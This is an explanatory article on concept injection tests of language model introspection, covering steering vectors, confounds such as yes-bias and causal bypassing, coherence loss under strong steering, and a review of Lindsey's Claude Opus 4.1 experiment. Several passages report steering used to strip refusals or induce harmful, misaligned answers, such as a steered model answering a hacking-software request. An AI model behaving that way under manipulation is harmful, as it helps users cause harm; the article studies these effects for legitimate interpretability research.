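# Steering Side Effects as Confounds in Tests of Language Model Introspection

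## How an internal state is altered and the model asked about it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. When asked what it is thinking, it will usually answer. The answer proves little, because the model was trained on text full of people describing their own thoughts and could produce the same kind of answer by imitating them. Research on introspection tries to find out whether any of these reports depend on what is happening inside the network.

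Since late 2025, a common way to test introspection has been to create an internal state on purpose. An experimenter alters the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt so that they resemble its numbers for some concept, such as bread, and then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the experimenter created the state, they know the right answer, which they wouldn't in ordinary conversation. But the alteration has side effects, and some can lead the model to answer correctly without any self-knowledge.

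*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, introduced the procedure and called it concept injection. In the paper's best-known result, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Lindsey's employer Anthropic, reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best setting.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 64. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The numbers a model computes along the way, including the residual stream, are its activations. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, anything an experimenter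 inserts at layer 20 can influence every later layer.

Attention moves information between positions, while the rest of a layer works on each position separately. From the residual stream at each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds at the current position. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the model stores them for reuse in the KV cache. Information from earlier tokens reaches later ones only through this cache. An alteration made during the first message of a conversation therefore changes the stored keys and values, and those changes remain after the experimenter stops altering the model's state.

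After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the next token is sampled from them. For a yes-or-no question, researchers often skip the sampling and subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes". If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 5, the difference is −4. If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%. At a difference of −1, it would be about 27%. Researchers can also apply the same conversion to the residual stream after an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which answer scores higher before the remaining layers have acted.

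### Building and adding a steering vector

To inject a concept, an experimenter first needs a direction in activation space that represents it, usually found by comparing activations on two sets of prompts. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on "Tell me about bread", just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same sentence with 100 other words in place of "bread". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead paired prompts asking the model to talk about a concept with prompts asking it to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction along which the pairs differed. To check the result, they switched on the "cat" vector during ordinary generation, and the model began talking about cats.

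The injection itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, α is the injection strength and h′ is what the next layer receives. This example uses three entries, though a real residual stream has thousands. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1, 0) on prompts about bread and (1, 1, 1) on prompts about other things. The steering vector is the difference, v = (2, 0, −1). While the model processes an unrelated question, its residual stream at that layer is h = (4, −2, 3). With α = 2, the experimenter adds (4, 0, −2), and the stream becomes h′ = (8, −2, 1).

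The added piece is about 4.5 units long and the original stream about 5.4, so this would be a very large push. You can't tell that from α = 2 alone, because a laboratory that had scaled its vector down to (0.2, 0, −0.1) would need α = 20 to make the same change. Strengths from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the lengths of the vectors are also known.

The recipe also does not guarantee that v represents only bread. A difference of averages keeps everything that separates the two sets of prompts, and Lindsey lists as a limit of the method that the vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

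### Layer, strength, position and timing

In the standard prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's scripted reply is "Ok." The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If the answer is yes, the model should also say what the thought is about. A second language model usually grades each response on whether it is coherent, whether it reports an injection (detection) and whether it names the right concept (identification). Detection is meaningful only if the model reports injections more often on trials with an injection than on trials without one, so researchers also need the false positive rate for every study.

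In each study, researchers then have to choose which layer to steer, how strongly, at which tokens, and whether to keep steering while the model answers. The table lists these choices for four models. The Claude row comes from Lindsey, the middle two rows from Lederman and Mahowald's *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), and the last row from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

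| Model | Layers steered | Strengths tried | Tokens steered | Steering during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | One at a time; best about two-thirds of the way up | 1 to 8 | From just before "Trial 1" onward | On |
| Qwen3-235B | One at a time, 15 depths | 3.5 to 6 | From just before "Trial 1" onward | On; off in one experiment |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One at a time, 8 depths | 3 to 11 | From just before "Trial 1" onward | On |
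| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21 to 42 together | 20 | First message and reply only | Off |

Researchers usually try many layers and strengths and keep what works. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose layer 37 and strength 4 for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* because that pair gave the highest rate of detection with correct identification. Headline rates are therefore best cases. At low strengths models mostly report nothing, and at high strengths their text becomes incoherent.

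If steering stays on while the model answers, the injection that the model is supposed to detect also acts on every word of the answer. Switching steering off before the question removes that influence, and the injection then remains only in the stored keys and values.

### What would count as introspection

Lindsey's paper sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, which requires the model's description of its internal state to be true. The second is grounding, which requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but may be ungrounded, since training could have taught it the phrase. The third is internality, which requires that the state not influence the description through text the model has already produced.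 Otherwise, the model could infer its state by reading its own transcript.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to pin down. It requires the model to represent the fact that it has a certain thought, before or while reporting it. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it normally would, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true and the stimulation caused it, but nothing in the model represented that it had this thought until the word came out. Lindsey does not demonstrate such representations directly. The indirect evidence comes from asking the model whether anything unusual is going on, because an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself produce an answer to that question.

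Other definitions of introspection are less strict or use different criteria. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a model's report of its internal state be accurate and causally linked to that state. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. On their account, a model introspects if it writes a sentence and correctly infers from the sentence's tameness that its temperature is low.

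Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject this. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep, and you wake up, read the thermometer and report a fever, you have not introspected. They require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. This is a version of what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people have to infer from your face or words but you do not. When Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test on four models, models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other evidence for privileged access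 as mixed. One model, after fine-tuning, predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior, but models' judgments of grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

### Five routes to a correct "yes"

Suppose an experimenter injects bread, asks the standard question, and the model answers "yes". At least five different processes could have produced that answer.

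1. The model reads its own odd output. Steering pushes bread into the opening words of the reply, those words become part of the input, and the model infers from them that something is wrong.
2. The answer scores shift whatever the question. The injection moves the model away from a firm "no", and would have done so for a question about geography.
3. The input seems odd to it. A model steered toward bread expects text about bread, so an ordinary prompt looks improbable, and it takes this as a sign of tampering.
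4. It registers an unusual activation without its content. Something in the network responds to the disturbance, but carries no information about what the disturbance means.
5. It recognizes the content. The model registers that a thought about bread is present and out of place.

The shift in answer scores comes in two forms, which cannot be distinguished using a single question. A yes-bias adds to the yes–no logit difference on every question, while compression shrinks that difference toward zero, weakening every confident answer. If the difference is −4, adding 3 and shrinking it to a quarter both give −1. On a question whose answer is a firm "yes", at +4, the same yes-bias gives +7 and the same compression gives +1. Controls that use only questions with the answer "no" will therefore detect either effect without showing which it is. Two papers report such shifts. *Introspection or entropy?*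 reports that injection raised the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, attributes most of the apparent detection in small models to noise that affects every yes-or-no question.

Lederman and Mahowald compare the odd-input route to noticing that the room is spinning and concluding that you are drunk, as opposed to feeling drunk. Some philosophers would call both introspection.

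Which of the five count as introspection depends on the definition. Reading one's own output meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but it fails Song and colleagues' test, because anyone could read the same output, and it fails Lindsey's internality criterion. Recognizing the content meets all three. Registering an unusual activation without recognizing its content probably does too, because an outsider would need a probe of the network to learn as much, and Lindsey explicitly allows that the model may represent only some property of the thought, such as its being unusual in context.

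A "yes" that results from shifted scores is accurate, is caused by the injection and doesn't depend on earlier output. Read literally, three of Lindsey's four criteria therefore admit it, as does Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Only the remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes it, and nobody has tested that criterion directly. Song and colleagues' definition is better at excluding it, since a third party could learn just as much by asking the model whether the Earth is flat. The odd-input route is harder to classify. An unsteered observer would find nothing strange in the prompt, which gives the steered model an advantage of sorts, but the model has registered a fact about the text rather than about itself.

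Even if the model names the concept correctly, its "yes" may not have come from introspection. Steering toward bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that answered "yes" for another reason may still say "bread".

### Causal bypassing

To show that a model's report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes with it. They hope that the intervention changes the report by changing the state. But the intervention may also affect the report without acting through that state. The report can then be accurate, and change when it should, without depending on the state at all. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this problem "causal bypassing" in November 2025, in an argument that Macar and colleagues take up.

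Any kind of intervention can change a model's report directly, rather than through the internal state the report is supposed to describe. Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also leave it with a stored fact, "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep repeating even if the preference vanished. A hint in a prompt may sway a model's answer and separately cause it to mention the hint. A steering vector for bread may make a model say that it is thinking about bread simply by making it talk about bread.

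Morris and Plunkett thought that bypassing was not a problem for the detection question in Lindsey's experiment. A bread vector is unrelated to the idea of having been injected, so they saw no way for it to produce the report "I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state. They thought identification was still highly vulnerable to bypassing.

One reply to the first part, prompted by the philosopher Derek Shiller, is that steering toward a concept may give a model something like a plan to bring the concept up. If the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, answering "yes" is the natural way to do that. Morris and Plunkett accepted that this might undermine detection as a test. Lindsey then tried a prompt that invites the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, and got similar results, which counts against this particular explanation.

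The original argument does not rule out other side effects, because it is based on what the vector means, and a side effect need not depend on that meaning. A vector for bread, or for nothing in particular, can make the model less likely to answer "no" just by disturbing the computation that produces that answer.

Morris and Plunkett argue more generally that the precision of the intervention limits what tests of this kind can show. If an experimenter could change one aspect of a model's state and guarantee that nothing else changed except as a result, a matching change in the report would be very strong evidence of introspection. Without that guarantee, the strength of the evidence depends on judgments about which other ways the intervention could have changed the report are plausible. Adding a vector to the whole residual stream is far less precise than the guarantee requires.

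Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report a single neuron's activation at a given token, then tested them on both the neuron's natural values and values the researchers had substituted. After ordinary training, the reports tracked the natural values closely but mostly failed to track the substituted ones, especially for neurons in late layers at early tokens. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activation from its surroundings. Including substituted values in the training largely fixed this.

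The paired test gives a stricter standard than any of the definitions above. Reports that follow only natural values indicate a bypass, while those that follow only substituted values indicate anomaly detection. Tang and colleagues call introspection faithful only when a model's reports follow both. A concept injection experiment tests only whether reports follow substituted values, because it never asks about a state the model arrived at by itself. The standard is harder to apply when a feature is spread over many neurons, since, as Tang and colleagues point out, it is then unclear what changing one neuron does to the feature. A concept like bread may have no single number to replace.

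## What stronger steering does to activations and text

Most research on steering aims to control what a model writes, for instance to make it more honest or more compassionate, rather than to test introspection. Stronger steering usually produces more of the wanted quality but worse text. Measurements from this research show how much an injection disturbs a model even when the model isn't asked to report on it.

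### The activation manifold

In a mid-sized model, the residual stream has about 5,000 entries per token, and ordinary text produces only a tiny share of the possible combinations of values. In the usual account of steering damage, ordinary activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like the Earth's two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The later layers received activations only from this region during training, so they decode those reliably, but training never shaped how they respond to points far outside it.

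Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so if normal activations lie near a curved surface, stronger steering carries the activation further off it. Similarly, someone who set off horizontally from the ground and traveled 100 km in a straight line would end up about 800 meters above the Earth's surface. After 6,000 km, they would be about 2,400 km above it. The distance is 60 times greater, but the height is roughly 3,000 times greater, which is why strong steering can be ruinous even when weak steering is nearly harmless. This is the favorable case, in which the steering direction starts out along the surface. A vector that points away from the surface moves the activation off it immediately.

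Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put this account into symbols. Let M be the region of ordinary activations at some layer and d(h, M) the distance from an activation h to it. Their first assumption is that, on inputs the model handles well, h almost always lies close to M:

Pr[d(h, M) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is a small distance and δ a small probability of failure. The second assumption, which they call validity decay, is that some function V(h) between 0 and 1 describes how reliably the remaining layers can decode h, and that V never rises as h moves away from M. Averaged over ordinary inputs, the validity at strength α is

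D(α) = E[V(h + αv)]

and they assume that D falls as the push grows in either direction, and that this fall causes most of the loss in the model's abilities. For D they chose a convenient smooth curve:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constant α₀ is the strength at which the straight line meets the manifold again. L sets how quickly validity falls on either side of that point, and p sets how steeply it falls further out. With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4.

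Xu and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to prepared pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's preference for the concept. Their total gives what the paper calls utility, the model's ability to produce a valid answer of either kind. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first rose in proportion to steering strength, then leveled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Curves built from D fitted these measurements closely, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) mostly above 0.95.

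The fits support the manifold less strongly than they appear to. Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to M or the validity of an activation. They inferred D from the decline it is supposed to explain, using a formula with up to eight adjustable numbers for each utility curve. A formula that flexible will fit most smooth peaks. Their utility score also falls when a model writes a readable answer that resembles neither prepared answer. They did observe that utility declines with steering strength, but the geometric explanation is still a hypothesis that needs other evidence.

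### Evidence for the account

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with ones altered by three common kinds of intervention, including one that shifts activations along a difference of averages. In each case, the distribution of altered activations was measurably different from that of the natural ones, even where the intervention had the intended effect on behavior.

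A more direct test is to move steered activations back near the manifold and see whether the text recovers. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a billion residual stream activations. They then mixed steered activations half and half with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps, which yields similar but more typical activations. On 500 steering directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction made the text more fluent at the same level of concept expression. It would not have helped if the text had been spoiled by talking about the concept itself. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. The text was still far from perfect, so either the correction is incomplete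 or leaving the manifold is only part of the problem.

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tried to prevent the problem. They collected activations on 500 prompts, found the main directions along which these varied, and kept only the part of each steering vector that lay in the space spanned by those directions. This let them steer toward several harmful traits at once while the answers stayed readable. The result fits the manifold account, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, so some of the benefit may come from weaker steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered along a curved path fitted to natural activations instead of a straight line, which also produced outputs closer to unsteered ones.

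### How fast coherence falls

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a range of steering strengths. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, which tends to make a model harmful in other areas too, and used the average change in its activations as a steering vector for the original model. They added the vector at the first 16 layers and gave the model 313 harmful requests. A second model graded each response's coherence from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 passed. Because the grade measured only coherence, a clear refusal could pass as easily as a clear harmful answer.

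| Strength | Responses that passed | Mean coherence | Responses both coherent and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 | 0 |

At strength 2.5, between the first two rows, 117 responses were both coherent and harmful. A small increase to strength 3 cut the count to 40. By strength 5 it was zero because the model had mostly stopped producing answers, though someone who looked only at that column might conclude that the model had become safe again. Any behavior that a model can only show in readable text, including a spoken self-report, will rise and fall in this way.

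In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured both activations and text. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. At the best settings, adding the same vector at every token raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100 and compassion from 25 to 78. Coherence was 89 and 87 respectively, compared with 94 or 95 under a normal prompt.

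As strength increased further, the change to the activations grew in length, and the activations moved farther along the steering direction. In a repeat on Qwen3.6-27B, this displacement reached about 50 standard deviations of the natural spread for honesty and about 100 for compassion. Values that extreme would essentially never occur in ordinary use.

Herbster and colleagues also asked how natural the steered text looked to the unsteered model under a normal prompt. For each token y_t of a steered response they took the probability the unsteered model gave it, and averaged the negative logarithms:

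H = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

A high cross-entropy means that the unsteered model assigned the text a low probability. With compassion steering on Llama, cross-entropy was lowest near the best setting, so moderate steering made the text look more normal. With honesty steering, it rose at high strengths. Responses to emotional prompts also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strength 4 and above. Since the limit was 1,024, many of these responses were probably cut off. Qwen's responses did not lengthen in this way, so length is not a reliable warning sign.

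### What a reader would see

As steering gets stronger, the steered topic starts to appear in the text, followed roughly in order by odd wording, drift from the point, repetition and garbled text. This order is approximate because it combines studies of different models, and several of these effects often appear together.

Leakage occurs because a token's logit depends on how well the final residual stream matches a direction associated with that token. If the steering vector for bread raises the logit of "bread" by 1 for each unit of strength, every unit multiplies that word's odds by about 2.7. A word with a probability of 0.1% would rise to about 2% at strength 3 and 29% at strength 6. Real models are less regular, since later layers transform the vector. But *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds the same tendency in a theoretical analysis, where words outside the target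 concept start to lose probability while the target's words are still gaining it. A reader who finds bread in an answer about tax law can tell that something is wrong and what the foreign topic is.

Odd wording tells a reader that the writer is not in a normal state, but often not why. Luo and colleagues steered a Llama model toward an "evil" persona and asked for its view on digital privacy. The reply began "As a beholder of the world's most supreme knowledge" and never became a complete sentence. The steered model may be poor at detecting its own odd wording while the steering lasts, because it judges how expected a word is with the same altered activations that led it to choose the word.

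A model that loses track of the question can write sentences that are each acceptable but together fail to answer it. Xu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is asked for a restaurant review and writes a Python script for collecting restaurant data. To notice this, a model has to compare the answer with the question, which it can do because both are in its input.

Repetition is visible without such a comparison. Luo and colleagues steered a model toward scientific testing methods, and it got stuck on "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". Readers can see both the damage and the concept in that loop. Repetition can also build up while the steering strength stays fixed, because the model keeps processing its own steered output. In the compassion conversations of Herbster and colleagues, the share of repeated four-word sequences within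 a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn.

At the highest steering strengths, the text becomes incoherent. One of the responses that Cao and colleagues recorded at strength 5 began with only formatting and end-of-text markers. Lindsey calls the corresponding state in Claude "brain damage". A reader can see that such a model is malfunctioning, but the model can no longer write a sentence saying so. Text is most useful as a clue at intermediate strengths, where it is already odd but the model can still comment on it.

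### Damage that the text does not show

A steered model can give a coherent answer even when its activations are abnormal. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt can produce exactly the activations that steering produces. The proof relies on prompts being made of discrete tokens. The activations they can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point will practically never land on another. The theorem holds at any steering strength above zero, so it does not show how much damage steering does. A steered activation very close to a natural one would satisfy the theorem and might do no harm.

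For three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that would produce a given activation. This search recovered the whole prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they instead took the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. A steered state was thus more like the original state with something foreign added than like the state another prompt would have produced. This difference was not apparent in the text. When steered away from refusing, Llama-3.2-1B answered a request for hacking software in fluent, ordinary prose.

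Steering can also make a model less capable in ways a reader could not detect from a single wrong answer. Herbster and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where it scored 82.2% without steering. At the same settings that gave coherence scores of 87 to 89, uniform steering lowered the exam score by about 13 points for honesty and about 7 for compassion. Stronger compassion steering lowered it below the 25% expected from guessing. A method that altered only the tokens that seemed to need it lowered the score by about 3 points or less, so most of the loss came from excess steering rather than from the trait.

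A yes-or-no answer also hides disruption, since one word leaves no room for odd phrasing. In Xu and colleagues' formula, D multiplies the score that the model would otherwise produce. If the same held for the yes–no logit difference on an unrelated question, that difference would shrink toward zero as validity fell. They did not fit the formula to such questions, but it suggests how answer scores could weaken well before the text degrades, in trials that a coherence filter would not remove.

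Not every change in the activations does damage. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect later computation. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the added vector δ satisfies W(h + δ) = Wh, so adding δ does not change the layer's output. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates pathways that the model does not normally use. These pathways can produce the expected behavior for the wrong reason, or cause changes that stay dormant until some other input triggers them. The two kinds of divergence are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, a measure of distance from natural activations responds to both alike, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

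### Comparing doses across studies

Chia and colleagues' models already became incoherent when steered toward a single trait at strength 2, while Herbster and colleagues got their best compassion results at that strength, with coherence at 87. The two groups used similar units, since a strength of 1 adds roughly the difference between the average activations with and without the trait. But they steered different models at different layers, and the size of that difference relative to the activations it is added to can vary.

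Steering strength does not reliably predict coherence within a single model either. In a control experiment, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and built a steering vector from the result. Adding this vector to the original model at strength 3 left all 313 responses coherent, whereas the insecure-code vector at the same strength had left 63 coherent. The control added its vector at four middle layers instead of the first 16, so both the vector and the number of additions had changed.

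A better measure of the push is its length relative to the activation it changes:

r = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

In the earlier example with three entries, the added vector was 4.5 units long and the stream 5.4, so r, the ratio of the two lengths, was about 0.83. Luo and colleagues set steering strength relative to the average activation length and found that steering often needed a vector about as long as the activation or longer. This ratio does not depend on how a laboratory scales its vector, but it does not measure direction, and a short vector that moves activations off the manifold may do more harm than a long one that moves them along it. A study that steers several layers also has to report r for each one, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

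The effect on the output needs its own measure. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities P and the unsteered model's probabilities Q on the same input:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering raises "yes" from 2% to 27%, as in the earlier yes–no example, the divergence is about 0.51. The cross-entropy that Herbster and colleagues used is closely related, but it also depends on how predictable the steered text is. It can stay low when a steered model repeats itself in a loop, because an unsteered model given that text assigns high probability to more repetition.

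Tests of introspection should measure the divergence on neutral prompts, not on the question about injected thoughts. A change in the answer to that question is the result under study, so also using it to measure how strongly steering disturbed the model would count the same effect twice. With r and the divergence on neutral text, readers could check whether two experiments disturbed their models to a similar degree. They cannot do this from the steering strengths alone, which were 4 for Gemma 3 27B and 20 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

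## Claude Opus 4.1: the first concept injection experiment

Many later injection studies borrow their prompt, grading and controls from Lindsey's experiment. It tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with "helpful-only" variants trained to avoid refusals and base models with no assistant training. Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 scored highest, at about 20%. Lindsey reports injection strength only as a multiplier, so readers have to judge how strong an injection was from its effect on the answers.

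### Prompt, vectors and grading

In the prompt, the user tells the model that half of the trials will include an injection. A model relying only on this information would have no reason to answer "no" more often than "yes". Yet in 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one, and neither did any other released model. Zero reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It also suggests that these models deny tampering by default rather than guess.

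For the systematic trials, Lindsey picked 50 words at random. Most name things, such as dust, trumpets, volcanoes and denim, and a few name abstractions, such as peace and secrecy. Lindsey made a vector for each word the same way as for bread. The activations were recorded just before the model writes about the word, so the vector may contain an intention to discuss the word as well as the concept.

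Lindsey injected each vector into the layer it came from, testing evenly spaced layers and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. There were 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. In each trial the model wrote 100 tokens at temperature 1, so its answers could vary between trials.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, a response had to be coherent and report a thought about the right word or a closely related one, either before naming the word or together with it. Responses that opened with the word failed, as did "Yes, I detect a volcano", which could describe an object rather than a thought. The grader's list of acceptable answers also included "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, which a model steered toward volcanoes might write without having noticed anything. The grading rules therefore left some room for leakage to pass as introspection, though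 most of the successes that Lindsey prints are more explicit, such as "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" for constellations.

Many successful answers also contain descriptions that nobody can check. When the injected concept was "poetry", Opus 4.1 compared the thought to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified and warns that the model may have made up the rest.

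### From denial to garbled text

At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied that there was an injected thought. It succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4, at about equal rates. Higher strengths caused "brain damage", in which the concept took over the response, and when the strength was high enough, the text was often garbled.

Opus 4.1's answers for "dust" changed with injection strength. At strength 2, it wrote that dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing" and concluded that it had detected an injected thought. At a high strength, it wrote, "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it were looking at some. With "vegetables", it lost track of being an AI and wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Increasing the strength did not produce a clearer report, because the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question.

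Both introspection and a side effect could produce this rise and fall. A weak injection might be too faint for the model to notice, or it might be too small to change a "no" to a "yes". At the highest strengths, the model can no longer write readable text, so correct reports would disappear under either explanation.

Opus 4.1 also needed stronger injections to report some concepts than others. Lindsey compared famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, with 50 vectors for each category, all at strength 2. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Such concepts may be easier to notice in a conversation that has nothing to do with them. But the vectors for abstract nouns may also be longer, in which case the same multiplier would give a larger dose.

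Sometimes the model denied the injection even though the concept leaked into its response. When "ocean" was injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection was strong enough to change the wording but not the answer, so leakage can occur without a "yes".

When "amphitheaters" was injected at a later layer, the model first denied detecting an injected thought. It then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The model probably inferred the injection from its own output, which the grading rules count as a failure. Lindsey saw this late recognition mostly with injections at later layers. These leave the model fewer layers to process the disturbance before it produces a word, which may be why the concept appeared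 in the text before the model recognized it.

### What choosing the best setting does to the rate

A success rate of about 20% in 50 trials is about ten successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Lindsey also reports the best combination of layer and strength for each model, which favors settings that scored well by chance. If ten settings all had a true success rate of 10% and were tested on 50 trials each, the best would score about 17% on average, but a repeat at that setting would average 10%.

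Selection can exaggerate a success rate, but it can't explain the successes themselves. Opus 4.1 didn't report injections when nothing had been injected, and a model that guessed would rarely name the right word. The exaggeration also seems modest. Strengths 2 and 4 gave similar results, and the layer that worked best here was also the best one when Lindsey tested whether Opus 4.1 could tell injected thoughts from text. With a slightly reworded prompt, the success rate was 18% in another 50 trials.

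To compare models, Lindsey subtracted each model's false positive rate from its best success rate. This inflates the scores, because it compares the highest of many rates with a single baseline. But another rule lowers them, since a success required naming the right concept, while any claim of an injection counted as a false positive. Some helpful-only variants often reported injections when there were none. The base models generally did too, and no base model scored above zero. Training as an assistant therefore seems to matter a great deal, though Lindsey can't say whether it creates the ability, brings it out, or mainly teaches the model to say "no" when nothing has been injected.

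### Claiming detection before naming the concept

The rule about word order excludes cases like "amphitheaters". If the model claims detection before it has written anything odd, it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey concludes that the detection must happen inside the network.

That is right, but a shift in answer scores also happens inside the network. Without an injection, Opus 4.1 typically begins "I don't detect any", while a successful answer may begin "I do detect" or "I notice". These answers diverge within the first few tokens, which the model chooses while the vector is active. If an affirmative opening normally has a 1% chance, its logit is about 4.6 below that of a denial. Narrowing the gap to 1.4 would raise the chance to 20%. The model then continues consistently with that opening, and steering supplies the concept.

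The shift must have been larger for some words. Lindsey produced the printed transcripts at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely token, so a "yes" had become the most likely opening for "constellations" at strength 2.

Lindsey accepts part of this argument, calling it unsurprising that a model talks about the concept after noticing an injection, since steered models generally do. The case for introspection therefore depends mostly on the first few tokens, and the other controls are useful to the extent that they show what changed those tokens.

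### Unrelated questions

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions with the correct answer "no" while injecting the same vectors. Half were factual, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and half were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" The injections did not increase the rate of "yes" answers. At high strengths, the model gave incoherent responses that were neither "yes" nor "no", but this did not happen at strength 2, where it did well on the detection question.

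This result rules out a side effect that turns every "no" into a "yes". It is weaker evidence against a smaller shift, because the scores behind a very firm "no" can move without changing the answer. The questions also differ from the detection question in what the model can naturally say after a "yes". A model steered toward volcanoes can easily bring them up after agreeing that it detects a thought, but not after agreeing that Australia is larger than Asia.

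### An impulse to talk about the concept

Derek Shiller's explanation is that steering gives the model an impulse to talk about the concept. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, he compares the experiment to pinching someone to test whether they can introspect on pain. If they say "ouch", the pinch has made them express pain, but they may not have reflected on it.

Shiller invents conversations with a model steered toward tomatoes. When asked for a joke, it tells one about a tomato. When asked about its favorite painting, it picks Warhol's soup cans, particularly the tomato soup one. When asked about an injected concept, it reports a vision of red tomatoes. Steering can explain the first two answers without any introspection, and it may explain the third in the same way.

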